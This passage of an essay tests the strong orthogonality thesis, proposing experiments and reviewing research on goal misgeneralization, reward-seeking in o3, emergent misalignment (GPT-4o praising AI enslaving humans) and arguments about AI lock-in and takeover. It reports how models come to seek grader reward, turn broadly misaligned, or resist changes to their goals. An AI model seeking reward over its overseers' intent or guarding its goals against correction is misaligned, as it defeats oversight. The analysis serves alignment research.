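instructed score = *k* − *h*(*U*)

trained score = *k* − *h*(*U*) − *c*(*U*).

Subtracting one from the other cancels out the difficulty of the goal and leaves *c*(*U*). Some invented scores out of 100 show how this works:

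| Goal | Instructed copy | Trained copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| Keep a sensor reading high | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Keep a forest healthy | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Find an input with a chosen SHA-512 output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forests are harder than paperclips for both copies, which is consistent with the thesis. Only the 17-point gap is evidence against it. The SHA-512 goal provides no evidence, because a copy that scores zero can't score any lower.

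Sixty goals may be too few. Suppose the measured average gap is 6 points, the gaps vary by about 10 points from goal to goal, and people agreed beforehand on an allowance of 5 points. The true average could then plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.5, so the result wouldn't settle whether it exceeds the allowance. With 600 goals, the range would shrink to 5.2 to 6.8, all above the allowance.

An average can also hide a large gap for one kind of goal, and the thesis is about every tractable goal. But the largest gap alone wouldn't be enough to refute the thesis, because it could be due to chance. If wanting a goal added no difficulty and the gaps varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the largest of 60 would be about 23 points. Researchers would have to train new copies for the goals with the largest gaps and see whether the gaps came back.

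Another difficulty is that developers have put enormous effort into teaching models to follow instructions, but would put very little into each of the 60 goals. A third copy of the model would help. It would get as much practice at looking after forests as the trained copy, but always under instruction. If it also scored 45, the low score was probably due to general damage from the training, rather than to wanting healthy forests.

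The gap would be evidence against the strong form if it exceeded the allowance, recurred for the same kinds of goals, and persisted when other teams used other training methods. It would not refute the strong form, since another design might still close the gap.

### Whether the model really has the goal

Training doesn't always produce the goal that the trainers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results and makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. They trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The agent looked incompetent at collecting coins, but it had apparently learned a different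 goal.

This problem is common enough that researchers have studied it on a large scale. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in a row, using over 100 training sequences, and tested them in more than 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. They concluded that features that stand out helped drive the agents' behaviour. If a trained copy did badly at keeping a forest healthy, it might have learned to pursue something more noticeable, such as a greener picture.

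A model might also learn to care about the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives a reason to expect this. During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each output, and aiming for high grades is a strategy that succeeds under almost any reward function. A model that learns this strategy is a paid agent, with grades as its payment. In the experiment with 60 goals, such a model would look committed to its goal, but the researchers would be comparing two paid agents.

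To detect reward-seeking, the researchers trained models on invented documents describing conflicting preferences held by the grader and some other authority, such as users or the law. They then checked whose preferences the models followed. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more.

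It isn't clear how general this result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. The models and their training were different, so the o3 result may still be right, but we can't assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

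A similar test would improve the experiment with 60 goals. After training a copy to want healthy forests, the researchers could convince it that its grader now prefers marbles. If the copy starts making marbles, they should leave it out of the comparison. They would have to announce this rule beforehand and apply it regardless of score. Otherwise defenders and critics of the thesis could each exclude only the copies whose scores count against their view.

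### What the training method favours

Even when training works, it may instil some goals more easily than others for reasons unrelated to how hard those goals are for a system to have. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewards. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a population.

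Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question and gives each of them a quarter of the time. Two of the answers are polite. Training rewards only accuracy, but one of the polite answers happens to be the most accurate, and one of the rude answers the least. Let *z* be 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a rude one, and let *w* be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability:

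| Answer | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, very accurate | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polite, fairly accurate | 1 | 1.0 |
| Rude, fairly accurate | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rude, inaccurate | 0 | 0.8 |

The average of *w* is 1, and in that case the Price equation is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.05, so the share of polite answers rises from 50% to 55%, although nobody rewarded politeness.

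With *w* defined this way, the equation is true by definition, like *A*(*U*) = *A*(*U*). It is still useful because researchers can estimate *w* from the rewards and the learning rule before they see how *z* changed, and their estimate can be wrong. In a simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait rose when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned rewards and fell when the correlation was negative. The curve reconstructed from the equation overlapped the observed one. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

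The simulation also illustrates a limit of reinforcement learning. If none of a model's possible answers shows a trait, training can't make the trait more common, however much reward it would earn. So if a model never behaves as though it wanted healthy forests, reinforcement learning alone can't give it that goal, and researchers would first have to show it examples. A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that this is a limit of the training method and doesn't show how hard it would be for a finished agent to have the goal.

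In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to quantify the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that people can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. It predicts that training on more varied tasks with the same amount of computing power will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

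To see why, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single task. A trick that works only on that task can earn rewards on all 10,000. If the model instead divides its attempts evenly among 100 tasks, each task's own trick can earn rewards on only 100 of them, while trying to please the grader could earn rewards on all 10,000.

*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy mathematical model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate by the end. Plotted against initial rarity on logarithmic scales, the required variety is close to a straight line, so it grows roughly as a power of the rarity. If the power were one half, for example, reward-seeking that was 100 times rarer at the start would need training ten times as varied.

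If these predictions are right, some goals are easier to train in than others. That would count against the claim that intelligence and goals have no relationship, and against the earlier wording of the strong form, under which *creating* an agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty. A defender of the current wording can call this evidence irrelevant, because that wording is about whether an efficient agent exists. This reply isn't new, since Arbital had long described the thesis as being about the whole range of possible designs and "not meant to be true of every particular agent architecture".

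### When the narrow goal is the harder one

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the programmer doesn't mention to the user. The model then unexpectedly began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selection of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans, compared with none of the original model's answers.

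The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent motive for writing it must have mattered. In the experiment with 60 goals, the goal a model learns may likewise depend on the apparent motive in its training examples, as well as on the goal pursued in them.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why the misbehaviour spreads. They studied models trained on examples of harmful advice in a single field, such as medicine. A model could fit those examples either by becoming bad in general or by giving bad advice only in that field. Models learned the narrow behaviour only when the researchers penalised changes to the model's answers on other subjects. The general behaviour fitted the examples better, survived random disturbances to the model better,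 and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text.

This is quite close to the comparison that the strong form needs. A cooperative model can easily write some wrong medical answers for an exam and answer everything else normally when asked. Training a model to behave this narrowly takes an extra penalty that training it to be generally bad does not. The narrow behaviour is therefore harder to train, at least in design effort, and the added difficulty doesn't come from the task.

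A defender of the thesis can answer that the narrow models exist and take no more computation to run. This seems right, since a network of a fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic for each word whatever it has learned. As the thesis is currently worded, the experiment even gives it a little support, because the behaviour that training disfavours turned out to be possible without extra computation at run time.

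The finding about random disturbances is harder to dismiss this way. An agent that keeps learning will keep changing, and if some goals survive change less well than others, an agent with one of those goals may need extra resources to protect it, a requirement the current wording does cover. The evidence that some goals need this protection is still slight, because these models did not rewrite themselves, and giving bad advice is more like a habit than a goal.

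Familiarity could explain much of the result. Novels, films and news reports are full of people who are bad in general, but far fewer describe doctors who lie only about medicine. A model trained on human writing therefore already has a well-developed concept of a villain, which a little further training can bring out. If researchers trained a new model on text in which people who are bad in only one way were common, the narrow behaviour might become easier to learn than the general one.

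Neither side of the debate about orthogonality can claim to have predicted this result. Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed beforehand failed to do so. The defender's answer was already in Arbital's remark about particular designs, which is older than the experiments. *If Anyone Builds It*, which gives a similar answer, came out several months after the first experiments.

### Whether values converge as models grow

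In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences of language models become more alike as the models improve, as one might expect if capable minds tended towards the same goals.

They described pairs of outcomes to various models and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then looked for the utilities that best explained its choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

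P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

These utilities explained the choices of more capable models better. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and their utilities were more similar to one another. We would expect the greater consistency from Taylor's argument about weak and strong minds, so the growing similarity is the more interesting finding for the orthogonality thesis.

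Critics doubt that the method measures values at all. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When the critics added a "no preference" option, the model mostly chose it. A method that forces a choice may make slight leanings look like strong values.

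Even if the similarity is real, capability may not be its cause. The most capable models learn from much the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways to be helpful and inoffensive. Models could therefore become more alike as they learn more, even if capability doesn't require particular values. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train equally capable models on very different material. In *Utility Engineering*, further training moved a model's preferences closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which is some evidence that the values aren't fixed.

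A defender can therefore reply that convergence among today's models shows what developers tend to produce. Defenders could have said this before 2025, since Bostrom's 2012 claim was only about which combinations are possible "in principle". But the reply would become much weaker if researchers deliberately trained models towards different values, on different data, and the values still converged whenever the models became more capable.

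*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a reason why that might happen. Any real decision involves so many interacting factors that nobody could calculate the value of every option. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. The paper argues that language models cope because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and use those values to judge what is relevant. It concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models, and that an intelligence cut off from values would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

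A person who makes paperclips for money also has to ignore most of the world, and she can do so without valuing paperclips for their own sake. So the frame problem doesn't clearly favour one terminal goal over another. The same paper says that language models take their goals from their users' prompts. If one model can apply what it learned from human writing to very different prompts, its ability to pick out what is relevant can't depend much on which goal it is pursuing.

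The argument still suggests that, in the experiment with 60 goals, the gap between trained and instructed models should be larger for stranger goals. If human values help a model notice what matters, training it to pursue a goal far from anything people care about might weaken that ability, while only instructing it to pursue the goal would not. To check that strangeness was responsible, the researchers could use pairs of goals that are equally hard for instructed models but differ in how often people write about wanting them.

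### One algorithm, many rewards

The best evidence on the other side comes from game-playing and robotics. Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2018) described AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and became stronger than the leading programs in all three. Hafner, Pasukonis, Ba and Lillicrap (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested the Dreamer algorithm on more than 150 tasks without adjusting its settings for each one. Dreamer also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

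Some of Dreamer's tasks share the same world and differ only in the reward. A simulated walker may be rewarded for standing, walking or running, and the same algorithm learns to do each. Nothing in the algorithm ties its skill to a particular aim.

How much this supports the thesis depends on a distinction that the AI researcher Beren Millidge draws in *Orthogonality is expensive*. Orthogonality in design means that people can build a system to pursue any goal, while orthogonality at runtime means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals. AlphaZero and Dreamer are evidence of orthogonality in design. Each new game or reward required new training, so a walker that had learned to run would not have stood still on request.

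Millidge's essay is about runtime orthogonality, which he thinks requires resources beyond those used to make plans. A flexible system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal because another goal might require it. A system that learns only from one reward may never record facts that don't affect that reward, in which case it can't recover them later. Specializing saves resources, so he expects real systems to fall between full flexibility and complete specialization.

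One commenter thought orthogonality in design had always been the core of the thesis and found the essay confusing until a footnote explained the distinction. Millidge moved the footnote into the main text and said he needed a better name for what he was discussing. The strong form is about design. If Millidge is right, a committed agent may even have an advantage, because it can specialize in the one goal it will ever have.

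The two copies in the experiment with 60 goals also differ in this way. The instructed copy relies on runtime flexibility and the trained copy doesn't, so specialization could hide a real loss in performance from wanting the goal. Suppose the trained copy loses 8 points because it has to protect its goal but gains 8 from specializing in forests. Comparing the two copies would show no gap. The third copy, which practises under instruction, would also gain about 8 points from specializing, so it would outscore the trained copy by about the 8 points lost to protecting the goal.

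Another commenter suggested that language models have limited orthogonality, since they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training text, roughly any goal a human might have. If so, even the instructed copy would do worse at strange goals, and a gap between the copies would be better evidence about the thesis than the trained copy's score.

Critics can dismiss the successes of AlphaZero and Dreamer much as defenders dismiss the failures. They can reply that developers choose rewards that their algorithms can learn from. They can also point out that the resulting agents never examine their goals, and many critics expect trouble when an agent does. Finally, an agent that earns a reward may not want what the reward was supposed to measure, as the coin experiment showed. Critics could have made all these replies before Dreamer's results came out.

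The replies are fair, but one efficient agent that really wanted its goal would count for more than many failures, since the thesis only claims that such an agent exists. AlphaZero and Dreamer don't provide that evidence, because nobody compared them with equally skilled agents that played chess or walked for pay. The two systems show that many goals are compatible with great skill at narrow tasks, which supports the weak form of the thesis somewhat and the strong form less.

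### The dispute over selection pressure

In April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* started an argument on LessWrong about what such evidence could show. The post separates "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality. It accepts the logical claim, which is only about possible minds, but rejects the empirical claim that crude goals remain a plausible end point under realistic training, self-modification and competition.

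According to the post, a highly capable agent that wants only paperclips has to do at least five things. It must:

- learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals,
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes,
- go on valuing paperclips after it discovers that it does so by accident,
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and
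- defend itself against competitors that pursue power more directly.

An agent that made paperclips for pay on the same scale would have to do most of this work too. A committed agent might differ only in having to keep valuing paperclips and resist changes to its motives. A paid agent's tastes could drift, as long as it still wanted the money. If either task takes many resources, that would count against the strong form, but the post argues for this mainly by analogy with evolution and human history.

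The post's main example is humanity. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, and once they had general intelligence, these drives grew into an interest in chess, abstract mathematics and rockets. The post infers that intelligence changes the goals it serves. Human history makes it less plausible that goals stay fixed by default. But people never had a single clear goal to lose, and few of them tried to stop their interests from developing, so the example is weak evidence of how hard it would be for a mind to deliberately keep its goal.

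Commenters also doubted that competition rewards intelligence as reliably as the post suggests. One pointed out that ants thrive because they are suited to their surroundings, and that swarms of simple programs that copied themselves and mutated quickly might defeat a few very clever agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the world, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

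The post calls lock-in the strongest objection. An AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once if it could then prevent any rival from arising. The post replies that such an AI would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, which would demand more intelligence. That is probably true, but the AI could value the extra intelligence as a means, as other agents do, and still want paperclips.

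Unlike most writing on either side, the post lists observations that would change its author's mind:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Self-modifying systems naturally protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping their options open.
- Agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
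- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs.
- A single AI takes control and locks in a crude goal before competition can have any effect.

Researchers could look for the third observation now by letting both kinds of agent compete in simulations. They could also look for the second and fourth if someone first specified how much drift counts. The first sets too high a bar for the other side, since a model that kept its target almost perfectly would also be a problem for the post's argument. The last would come too late to help anyone. According to the post, it would also make the view less comforting but not necessarily false.

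The most substantial reply came from a commenter who thought the post had attacked a claim that the thesis doesn't make. The commenter took both forms of the thesis to be about designing a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, not about growing one or finding one through a competitive search over programs. On this reading, the strong form says that in a universe without competitors, someone with that understanding could build a mind with any goal, and that the added difficulty would be proportional to the goal's complexity. The commenter agreed that competition makes some goals likelier than others, and called the opposite claim "trivially false."

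The post's author replied that the strong thesis says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that this was the claim in dispute. Another commenter complained that the post switched between denying that we should *expect* a self-improving AI to keep a crude goal and denying that it *can* keep one. This complaint seems justified, because evidence about competition bears directly on the first claim and only indirectly on the second.

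### A clarification or another hedge

The commenter's reply places three conditions on the thesis. One of them, that the thesis concerns possible designs, only clarifies it. Arbital had already described the thesis as an assertion about the "logical design space" of minds, so this condition was not invented in 2026 to escape an awkward result.

Excluding competitors is also reasonable, because researchers can measure how much an agent needs without making it compete. But an inefficiency that the thesis permits can become decisive under competition. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 10% a year and another's by 9.7%, because the second uses a little of its resources to protect its goal. After a hundred years the first has about 1.3 times as much as the second, and after a thousand years about 15 times as much. By Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency, an inefficiency this small wouldn't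 refute the strong form, so the thesis and the post's claim about competition could both be true.

The condition about deep understanding is a bigger problem. Developers train today's most capable AI systems rather than designing them from scratch, and they only partly understand the results. If the thesis covers only minds that someone designed with deep understanding, a defender can set aside every unfavourable result from present systems by saying that the developers didn't understand enough. No one has said how much understanding would be enough, so defenders could still make this excuse in twenty years. Used this way, the condition is an open-ended exclusive hedge, and it could protect the thesis even if no one appealed to tractability.

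The thesis doesn't need this condition, though. It concerns the best possible committed agent, which may have a design that only a very knowledgeable engineer would find, and it doesn't matter how an agent came to exist. Systems that developers have grown are possible agents too. If one of them really wanted paperclips and made them as efficiently as any paid agent, the defender would surely count it as a success. So present systems remain within the scope of the thesis, but the lack of understanding is a reason to give their failures less weight.

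How much a failure counts against the strong form depends on what the developers knew. A defender could make the hedge definite by saying in advance how well developers must understand a model. The standard might be, for example, that they can predict from its internal workings what it will pursue in untested situations. A failure would then count heavily against the strong form if the developers met the standard, and little otherwise.

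The commenter wrote "I don't know" about whether the strong form was true, and mentioned the goal about paperclips and the number 4 as a possible problem. Even if the strong form is true, a thesis about what an ideal designer could do is of limited help to people who have to decide whether to release a system they have grown. They need to know which goals their own methods tend to produce. The experiments on reward-seeking and emergent misalignment bear directly on that question, whatever they show about orthogonality.
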